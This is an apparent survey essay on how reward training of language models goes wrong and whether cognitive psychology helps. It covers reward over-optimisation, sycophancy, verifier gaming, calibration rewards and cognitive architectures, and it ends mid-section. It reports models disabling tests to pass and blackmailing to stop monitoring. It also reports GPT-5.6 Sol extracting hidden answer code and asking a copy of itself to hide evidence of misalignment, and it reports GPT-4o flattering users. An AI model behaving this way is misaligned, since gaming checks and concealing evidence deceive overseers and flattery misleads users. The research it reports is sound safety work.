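Whether cognitive psychology would improve reward training depends on how the training goes wrong. Three failures have the most evidence. A language model can earn higher and higher scores from a reward model while its answers get worse. It can learn to agree with users when it should correct them, and it can pass an automatic check without doing the task. Researchers have reproduced all three in experiments that change one part of the process and hold the rest fixed, so they can attribute the result to that part, at least for the models and tasks they tested. Incidents with released products show that such failures also occur in use. But developers usually change several things at once, so researchers can seldom tell which part of training caused an incident.

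### Over-optimising a reward model

Suppose that a reward model judges most answers well but greatly overrates one in a thousand, perhaps because of odd formatting. A developer who draws 10 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 1% chance of drawing an overrated answer. With 1,000 answers, the chance is about 63%, and the overrated answer will probably win. Drawing more answers therefore improves the result at first but later selects the reward model's mistakes. This procedure, called best-of-N selection, does not change the language model's weights, but researchers often use it in place of training because both favour answers that the reward model scores highly.

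Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so that they could compare the score being optimised with the score that was supposed to matter. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point using K, the average, over the model's answers, of the logarithm in the drift penalty. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of K, so doubling the improvement required about four times the movement. The gold score then declined as K increased further.

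The 2023 study did not find a clear law for how the result depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the attainable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Moving further from the starting model helps until K reaches about ln M. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to support more optimisation, and continuing risks exploiting errors. Because this limit grows logarithmically, adding data helps only slowly. With the constants left out, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable improvement by only about 40%.

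Aouad and colleagues tested the law by having a 70-billion-parameter gold model choose between pairs of answers and training much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The peak gold score grew about as slowly as they predicted, even when random noise reversed a third of the choices. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

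A developer can respond by collecting more comparisons, stopping the optimisation earlier or combining several reward models. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback also slows the decline, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round. These remedies mostly delay over-optimisation, but it is hard to see what a theory of cognition would add. The gold model has no moods or social motives, yet the failure still appears, because training searches hard for high values of a score estimated from limited data. A theory of how people choose might extract more from each comparison, but nobody tested that here, and Aouad and colleagues leave experiments with human preferences to future work.

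### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes when reward training makes it worse. Suppose that a starting model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers, that agreeing answers all score 1 point more than corrections, and that the coefficient β of the drift penalty is 1. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.7), raising the share of agreeing answers to about 40%. Halving β multiplies the starting odds by 7.4 instead and raises the share to about 65%. A model that strongly favors the correct answer before reward training is fairly well protected. If it agreed with the false claim only once in a thousand answers, even the weaker penalty would keep the share below 1%.

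The same calculation predicts that optimisation will reduce sycophancy when the reward model scores corrections higher. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a false suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection amplified the existing preferences, making answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

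They propose subtracting a penalty when an answer endorses a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 1 point cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at the original 20%, but does not lower it. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model least, but they did not train a model with it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The method needs a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement by tone or selective emphasis, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

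*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy because a choice between two answers cannot fully separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. If raters consistently prefer agreement, more of the same comparisons will only teach the reward model that preference more accurately. But a developer can also change how answers are scored, as the agreement penalty does. The public reward models also favoured corrections on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tried.

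Psychology can help here by explaining how raters judge answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward sycophancy is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since someone who holds a misconception may prefer the answer that confirms it. The conjecture is untested, but if it is right, developers could make the model less sycophantic by having different people write the prompts and rate the answers, without changing the model's design.

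### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished.

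The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI does not report removing the changes one at a time to compare their effects. The incident is therefore good evidence that the failure reached users, but weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up signal.

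OpenAI's launch checks for the update did not include a sycophancy test. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The fixes were ordinary. By OpenAI's account, new instructions in the system prompt (text that the developer places before every conversation) reduced much of the harm within days. The company then restored the old version, and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch. A theory of cognition might have suggested what to test for, but the expert testers had already noticed signs of the problem.

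### Passing the check without doing the task

Incomplete checks led to shortcuts in several RLVR experiments. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed which trains went east. A verifier (the program that checks the output) accepts both answers if it checks only whether each train is labelled correctly.

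Helff and colleagues therefore added a second check, which renames every train and car but keeps attributes such as colour. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions "train0" fails because no train has that name.

GPT-5 and other models trained with RLVR produced such lists, while GPT-4o and other models trained without it produced none. GPT-5-mini produced them 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The two groups also differ in many other ways, so the stronger evidence comes from a training experiment. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models with the same RLVR procedure and changed only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, a gap between the two checks appeared partway through training and kept growing. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

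So a better grader prevented the shortcut without any change to the model's architecture or any theory of how people infer rules. But the result covers only one kind of puzzle, and the renaming trick depends on knowing exactly which changes should leave a correct answer intact, which is easy for a logic puzzle but much harder for a business plan.

A model's habits before RLVR also affect whether it learns to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could solve the problem, or cheat by rewriting either the problem or the file that tested its solution. Because the arithmetic is easy to check separately, the researchers could count exactly how often a model passed without solving the problem. Of eight models that went straight into RLVR, two learned to cheat.

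Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before starting RLVR. About 1.2% of the examples cheated but survived the usual filter, which kept every example that passed the test. Several models that had not learned to cheat before now did, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems. It nearly always disabled the test, as some of the examples had. A smaller model that had discovered cheating through RLVR alone changed the target number instead. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same examples and still did not cheat. The results fit the earlier point that rewards reinforce whatever successful strategies a model already tries. They also suggest another simple remedy, checking the examples themselves and not just whether they passed.

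Some verifier errors do more harm than others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that some studies found RLVR robust to verifier noise of up to 20%, while others found that the noise amplified cheating. Its own experiments kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers constant and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Cheating rose as more prompts shared it, presumably because a trick that works on many prompts is rewarded far more often.

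Developers should therefore look hardest for systematic errors, and they can start before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many unusual outputs to find those it wrongly accepts. Developers can also check the verifier during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language-model experiment in which the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

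Such repairs still do not assess the model's reasons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested a verifier that checked only the final decision, and it did no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones, with an error rate of 50.4%. Critics of output-based rewards are right about this gap. But the same experiment used an exact score for why a decision was reached, which the researchers built from the written rules governing that decision. The task supplied the missing information, and most tasks do not have such explicit rules.

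### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking would be more worrying if it changed how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, an Anthropic study reported such a change in models trained in the company's production environments. Outside researchers don't have Claude's weights or the details of those environments, so two groups rebuilt the experiment with open models.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, with prompts that described ways to cheat. Afterwards, an automated auditor probed the model in conversations written to elicit misconduct. Two further scenarios gave it the chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for breaking the law. Average misalignment across these measures rose as the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs that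 never learned to cheat, or in models trained in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed.

Jose and Stastny also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. This result most favours the critics' premise, although the remedy was only a line or two of instructions. Models trained with and without those instructions both earned their rewards by cheating but behaved differently elsewhere, so the rewards did not determine what else the models learned.

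The instructions worked less well when the researchers tried to turn them into a belief. They trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then defended this view under questioning and in debate, and approved more of its own cheating. But after reward training, it was more misaligned than the models that had cheated without any inoculation, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

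The effects of documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning did spread as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the association between cheating and general bad character. A theory of how a model's concepts are connected might predict such cases. However, Jose and Stastny tested only one model in one environment and inferred the associations from its behaviour.

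The second group, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models, and all four learned to cheat when the prompt described how. In the four most misaligned of those runs, the overall misalignment score was only about 4–6%. A model that had learned about the cheats from synthetic documents framed the colleague in 65% of trials, but its overall score was 12.8%. A comparison model that could not cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment. In another setting, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned after it learned to cheat.

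Jose and Stastny also note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so it worked in only one of the two replications. Closing the loopholes that developers can find looks like the safer remedy.

### Cheating by recent models

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated so often in one evaluation that its score depended heavily on how the cheating was counted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

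In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, but it thinks the prompts and task wording can affect the rate. Clearer instructions might therefore reduce the cheating. METR tested a finished model and did not vary its training, so it could not determine how much of the cheating came from RLVR.

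The evidence on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models, has a similar gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research that found the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it. One might expect this from a system trained to raise its score, but the finding does not show which training was responsible. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

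METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. METR may worry more if later models appear to cheat much less, because those models may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

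## Training experiments that use theories of human cognition

Liu, Gong and colleagues did not test their suggestions about partial reinforcement and shaping, but other researchers have used psychological ideas in training and measured the results. Some started from a theory of how people value outcomes, others from the habits of good problem solvers or from records of what people choose. Researchers can check whether the psychology caused a gain by running an ablation, in which they remove or alter one part of a method and measure how much the result changes.

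### Prospect theory as a model of the rater

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people turn down gambles that would pay off on average. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they expected. An employee who expected a bonus of 50 and gets 40 may feel that she has lost 10. The value function gives the subjective worth of a gain or loss of size x:

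value of a gain = x^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent of 0.88 and the loss weight of 2.25 in 1992 from people's responses to monetary gambles. Both numbers are medians, and individuals differ. With these numbers, a gain of 10 is worth about 7.6 and a gain of 20 about 14, which is less than twice as much. A loss of 10 is worth about −17.1, so a fair coin toss to win or lose 10 has an average value of about −4.7, and a typical person refuses it.

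Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this function to language models. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single answers that someone has labelled good or bad, whereas Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. An answer isn't a sum of money, so they measure the outcome by r, the logarithm from the drift penalty, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was at the start. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model would now give. They also replace the power curve, which makes training numerically unstable, with the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model:

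value of a good answer = w₁ / (1 + e^−β(r − z))

value of a bad answer = w₂ / (1 + e^−β(z − r))

The goal of training is to raise these values. Suppose β is 0.5, z is 0.3 and both weights are 1. A good answer has a value of 0.73 once it has become 10 times as likely, 0.90 at 100 times and 0.96 at 1,000 times. Each further tenfold increase adds less value, just as people value each extra gain of money less. If r rises for the model's answers in general, z rises too, and the value of the good answer hardly changes.

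Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same preference data twice, once with DPO and once with KTO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the DPO model scored 40.0% and the KTO model 53.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the scores were 44.1% and 52.6%. The two models scored nearly the same on tests of general knowledge and coding. A KTO model trained on only one answer from each pair, half the data, still scored 50.0% on GSM8K.

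The ablations show that the shape of the value function matters. The GSM8K score fell to 49.5% without the reference point, to 42.5% with a curve that flattens out for gains but keeps falling for losses, as DPO's does, and to 42.0% with a straight line. With the straight line, the BIG-Bench Hard score also fell sharply, to 6.1%.

But the S-shape may help for reasons other than its resemblance to human judgement. It flattens at both ends, so an answer whose probability has already moved a long way in either direction has little effect on training. If the model has made an answer labelled "good" far less likely, the label may be wrong, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that ignoring such cases protects KTO from noisy data. Statisticians limit the influence of outliers in much the same way without using a theory of the mind.

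KTO sets both weights to 1 by default, so it leaves out the best-known part of prospect theory, that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that after adjusting for the numbers of good and bad answers, it was usually best to give good answers equal or somewhat greater weight. When they halved the weight of good answers, so that bad ones counted twice as much, the BIG-Bench Hard score fell from 52.6% to 30.5% and the GSM8K score fell to 47.0%, although coding improved slightly. Of the settings they tried, this was the closest to the human loss weight of 2.25, but the comparison is inexact because KTO's weights depend on an answer's label and not on whether r lies above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues also think that weighting losses more heavily might suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

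Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that older methods succeed partly because they already resemble prospect theory. They define a family of "human-aware" training objectives, which includes DPO and Proximal Policy Optimization, and compare two methods from the family with two outside it. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. With only two methods on each side, the comparison can't show whether the human-aware part caused the difference. The researchers explain that the name doesn't mean a simple formula is fully aware of human behaviour, and they think the curve for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

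Other researchers have found KTO useful for practical reasons. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies it to the factual accuracy of reasoning models, describes it as robust when good and bad labels are unevenly distributed. Its simple labels also make it well suited to learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the kind of feedback that OpenAI added before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. However, the value function does not distinguish approval of a correct answer from approval of a flattering one. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, KTO moves towards the majority's preference when labels conflict, so it will make a model more flattering if most users approve of flattery.

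### Distorted probabilities and humanline training

Prospect theory also describes how people distort probabilities. They give too much weight to extreme outcomes, such as a jackpot, and too little to moderate ones. If a gamble has a 20% chance of paying $100 and a 60% chance of paying $50, a player might treat the chances as 30% and 50%. KTO leaves out this part of the theory, on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers a model could give.

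*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses prospect theory to offer a partial explanation for why online training usually gives better results than offline training. In online training, the model keeps generating new answers for a reward model or a program to score. In offline training, it learns from a fixed collection of answers, which is cheaper. The paper proposes that fresh answers come closer to the range of answers that people imagine the model could give. Answers from a much weaker or stronger model match that range poorly.

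Their method makes two changes to an existing training objective:

- Reference syncing replaces the fixed starting model with a recent copy of the model in training. Every k steps, the reference becomes the model as it was one step earlier.
- Asymmetric clipping limits how much each token can count. The method divides the token's current probability by its probability under the reference model and cuts off the ratio at 0.22 and 4.48.

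If a token's probability has risen from 2% to 6%, the ratio is 3 and clipping has no effect. If it has risen from 2% to 10%, the ratio is 5, so the method counts it as 4.48 and the token stops contributing to the update. The limits of 0.22 and 4.48 are e^−1.5 and e^1.5, so they are equally far from a ratio of 1 on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions and compared its answers with those of a stronger model. Online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those from offline training. With the humanline changes, training on offline data did about as well as online training. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports a win rate of just over 15% for offline training and roughly 25% for humanline training. For one algorithm, humanline training on offline data was more than six times faster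 than online training.

They also trained a smaller model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Ordinary training became significantly worse when the model generated new answers only once every 64 steps. With the same schedule, the humanline version reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as fully online training.

In the ablation, syncing accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the results were as poor as those of ordinary offline training, and clipping was needed only to close the rest of the gap. Syncing is motivated by the way people's expectations shift as a model improves, and clipping by the way people distort probabilities. But an engineer could also propose both changes just to keep the comparison current and the updates small. The experiments did not include the control needed to test the psychology: an equally strong distortion that differs from the human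 one, such as one that underweights extreme outcomes.

The mathematics result makes the psychological explanation less convincing, because no human rater judged those answers. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh suggest that human perception may still matter because the reasoning is in human language. A simpler explanation is that the changes help with stale data regardless of where the score comes from. Liu and colleagues did not measure how people perceive the probabilities of text. They assume that the distortion has the same shape as for money, because measuring it over so many possible outputs would be impractical. They also warn that the method has matched online training in experiments but is not guaranteed to do so, and that it did significantly worse on the quarter of the data to which the starting model gave the lowest probability.

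Even so, the method could be useful as a cheaper way to train. According to Chicago Booth, Ethayarajh says the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a scalable combination of online and humanline training. But the method makes better use of the scores it is given and does not correct them, so a reward model that overrates flattery will still overrate it.

### Habits of good problem solvers

Experiments based on theories of human problem solving have produced better-controlled evidence. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, the number game that Khalifa and colleagues adapted for their cheating experiment. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach a target of 32 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after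 the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

To explain the difference, the researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning:

- Verification is checking a result, for instance by working out whether a sum really equals the target.
- Backtracking is abandoning an approach that has failed and trying another.
- Subgoal setting is choosing an intermediate target, such as making an 8 first.
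- Backward chaining is reasoning from the goal to what it requires. A player who needs 75 might look for a number that divides it.

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, especially verification and backtracking, which gave the reward more to reinforce.

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish this. Before the reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues therefore primed the models by fine-tuning them on a small set of Countdown solutions that showed particular habits. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Priming with empty reasoning, or with meaningless placeholder text as long as the real examples, left it at roughly 30–35%, so extra text alone did not produce the gain.

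Llama did just as well after priming with examples that used the habits but reached wrong solutions, so correct answers were not responsible either. In another experiment, the researchers continued Llama's pre-training on mathematical web documents. They trained one version on documents rich in the four habits and another on documents with few of them. Both sets were rewritten in the same format, and each totaled 8.3 million tokens. After reinforcement learning, the first version matched Qwen and the second improved only a little.

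These controls are strong evidence that the habits caused the improvement on this game, though the evidence for each individual habit is weaker. When Llama had learned all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced the other two. Gandhi and colleagues expect different habits to be useful for other tasks, such as coding or creative writing.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to psychology. The researchers chose the habits partly because human experts use them, and they cite Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's work on human problem solving. But backtracking and backward chaining are also old computer search techniques, which a programmer could have recommended without studying people. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) relates forward and backward chaining to inference in formal logic and calls it debatable whether a model's written reasoning is meant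 to resemble human cognition. No control compared a human strategy with an equally effective one that people do not use.

The four habits have nevertheless become a convenient vocabulary for describing models. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses them as a baseline for its own way of classifying reasoning, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) has a model label reasoning steps with them. But the labels describe text, which can change while the skill remains. Late in its training, for example, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until it found the right one.

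These reasoning habits do not prevent reward hacking, because they help a model do whatever earns rewards. A model that reasons backwards from "the tests must pass" may write a correct program or edit the test file. Fine-tuning introduced the cheating that Khalifa and colleagues observed, and reinforcement learning strengthened it because it earned rewards, which is also how Llama developed its new habits.

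### Scoring confidence as well as correctness

Gandhi and colleagues suggest studying other habits, including recognising what one already knows. Psychologists treat this as part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Ordinary RLVR does little to encourage it. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a confident mistake scores the same as admitting ignorance, so even a wild guess can raise the score but never lower it.

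Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, address this with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and then states its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

At 80% stated confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, and a wrong answer earns 0 − 0.8², or −0.64. A model that is right 80% of the time therefore earns an average of 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.64, at that confidence. At 100% stated confidence, it would earn 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.60. Its average would also be 0.60 at 60% stated confidence.

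If p is the true chance that the answer is correct, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The first term grows with p, which rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. The second is a penalty that is zero when the stated confidence equals p.

A poorly designed confidence reward lets a model score well by giving wrong answers on purpose. If developers reward only the match between confidence and correctness, a model can give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve this. Another common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. With this penalty, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average if the model reports 30% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. Under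 RLCR, the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring RLCR's squared penalty, which can never exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In many of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs with the needed facts so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 0.37 for ordinary RLVR, equivalent, for example, to stating 90% confidence and getting 53% of answers right. RLCR reduced the gap to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy.

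The researchers also varied whether the models wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence:

| Training | Uncertainty analysis | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | No | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| RLVR | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 |
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. The written analysis, which looks most like human introspection, helped much less. But the researchers only changed the prompts when testing the finished models, so they did not find out how RLCR would perform if trained without such analysis. The formula comes from forecasting theory, not cognitive psychology. Glenn Brier published the squared penalty in a weather journal in 1950.

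On six other sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for RLVR and 0.40 for the model before either kind of training. In an experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. A separate classifier that judged the RLVR model's answers did as well as RLCR on mathematics and nearly as well on the original questions, so developers can get much of the benefit without changing how the main model learns. The RLCR model still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other, particularly on unfamiliar material.

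Of the methods in this section, RLCR most directly fixes a fault in the reward, since ordinary RLVR encourages bluffing. However, it does not close loopholes in the check. In the earlier coding example, a program fitted to the visible tests always passes them, so a model that submits it with 100% confidence earns the full reward of 1, the same as for a real solution. The stated confidence predicts whether the answer will pass the check, so it is informative about correctness only if the check is sound.

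### Human choices as the target

Some researchers train language models to predict what people do. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, is a pre-trained language model fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. The model receives the description of each task as input, but training corrects only its predictions of the tokens that record people's choices. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* that Centaur predicted behaviour better than specialised cognitive models but offered little explanation of it.

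Zhu and colleagues tried to train a model to explain people's choices as well as predict them. They used a large collection of risky choices, such as one between a certain $27 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The model wrote out its reasoning and then predicted what share of people chose each option. The main reward was 1 minus the error in that prediction. For example, if 71% of people took the gamble and the model predicted 60%, the reward was 0.89. The model could earn up to 0.5 more for formatting its answer correctly and giving it after its reasoning.

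They compared this with ordinary and Centaur-style fine-tuning, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and 1,462 test problems. The mean squared errors were 0.0148 for reinforcement learning, 0.0144 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0155 for the Centaur method. All three typically missed by about 12 percentage points, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Reinforcement learning also required much more computation, so its advantage is in its explanations, not its predictions.

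The explanations mostly referred to expected value (an option's average payoff) and risk aversion. To check whether they depended on the data, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary person who always takes the option with the higher expected value. The model's reasoning shifted towards calculating and comparing expected values, as it should have. It still mentioned risk aversion occasionally, perhaps because the prompt described the choices as human. A weaker model with 2 billion parameters failed to calculate expected values properly, and it predicted choices significantly worse after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

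The method therefore depends on psychology that the model learned in pre-training. Zhu and colleagues think that a model trained in a world without prospect theory would probably not have discovered it this way. Prospect theory also may not be the best predictor of risky choices. They cite earlier results in which a neural network built around prospect theory had an error of 0.0204, while a more flexible network that mixed several theories had an error of 0.0113.

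A reward model predicts human preferences, so a better model of people would help reduce reward hacking where the reward model misjudges what raters want. But it can make the problem worse where raters want the wrong thing. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with their mistake to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an accurate reward model scores the agreeing answer about 0.85 points higher. If the starting model agrees in 20% of its answers and β is 1, training raises that share to about 37%. A less accurate reward model that predicted an even split among raters would leave it at 20%.

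Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a reward model will work under optimisation. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on gambles from the same collection as the training problems, not on the unusual cases that optimisation leads to. In RLVR, a model of human choice has no role unless developers change the check that determines the reward.

A theory of human error could help if it let developers distinguish what raters choose from what they would endorse on reflection. For instance, if raters reliably overrate confident language, developers could estimate the size of that bias and subtract it. But they would need independent evidence about which answers are better, such as expert checks. Predicting raters' choices more accurately does not provide that evidence.

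### Rewards that still depend on outputs

These methods change how developers interpret feedback, which examples a model is trained on and which outputs earn a reward. None of them measures a belief, a memory or a feeling of uncertainty inside the network. KTO and humanline use the probabilities that the model assigns to text, not the activations that produce them. RLCR's reward is behaviourist in Byrnes's sense because it depends only on the answer, the stated confidence and the known solution.

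The same is true of the reasoning that Zhu and colleagues collected. The reward depends on the final prediction and the format, so a false account of how the model reached its prediction would receive the same reward as a true one. They swapped reasoning between the original and trained models, and their analyses as a whole suggest that better reasoning contributed to better predictions. But reasoning can influence a prediction without describing everything that produced it.

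Similarly, a model trained with RLCR could report 60% confidence because an internal state tracks its doubt about that answer, or because it has learned that it gets about 60% of such questions right. Models of either kind could earn the same reward on familiar questions but might behave very differently on a new kind of question. To reward the doubt itself, a developer would first need a reliable way to read it from the model's activations.

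## Architectures modelled on human cognition

Developers can look for a model's goal in its activations, or they can build the system so that the goal is stored in a more readable form, such as a line of text in a separate memory. A cognitive architecture allows this because it divides a mind or an AI system into parts, such as memory, perception and action selection, and specifies how they interact. Researchers have built such architectures since the 1970s to simulate human thinking, and several researchers now propose putting a language model inside one. Of all the ways to add psychology to a language model, this one uses psychology most literally as a blueprint. But most of the proposals are still designs, and the training experiments with human-like memory have used small networks.

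### What a cognitive architecture specifies

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes each architecture by a chain of five things: the information a mechanism uses, the event that triggers it, the control action that follows, the resulting change in the system's state, and what the system learns. A list of parts would explain little, because almost any program has a memory and a way to act.

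Soar and ACT-R, two well-known architectures, both work by if-then rules but use them differently. Soar repeatedly selects an operator, which is a possible next step. If its rules do not determine which operator to select, it reaches an impasse and sets up a smaller problem of how to choose. Once it solves that problem, it saves the solution as a new rule so that the same impasse does not recur. ACT-R keeps different kinds of information, such as the current goal and a retrieved fact, in separate buffers. Each fact has an activation level (unrelated to the activations of a neural network) that determines how easily ACT-R can retrieve it, and each rule has a utility that affects how often ACT-R uses it. Both numbers change with experience.

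Psychologists can test details like these. EPIC, another architecture, runs perceptual, cognitive and motor processors in parallel but with certain shared bottlenecks, so psychologists can use it to predict how much two tasks will slow each other down.

### One decision cycle in a language agent

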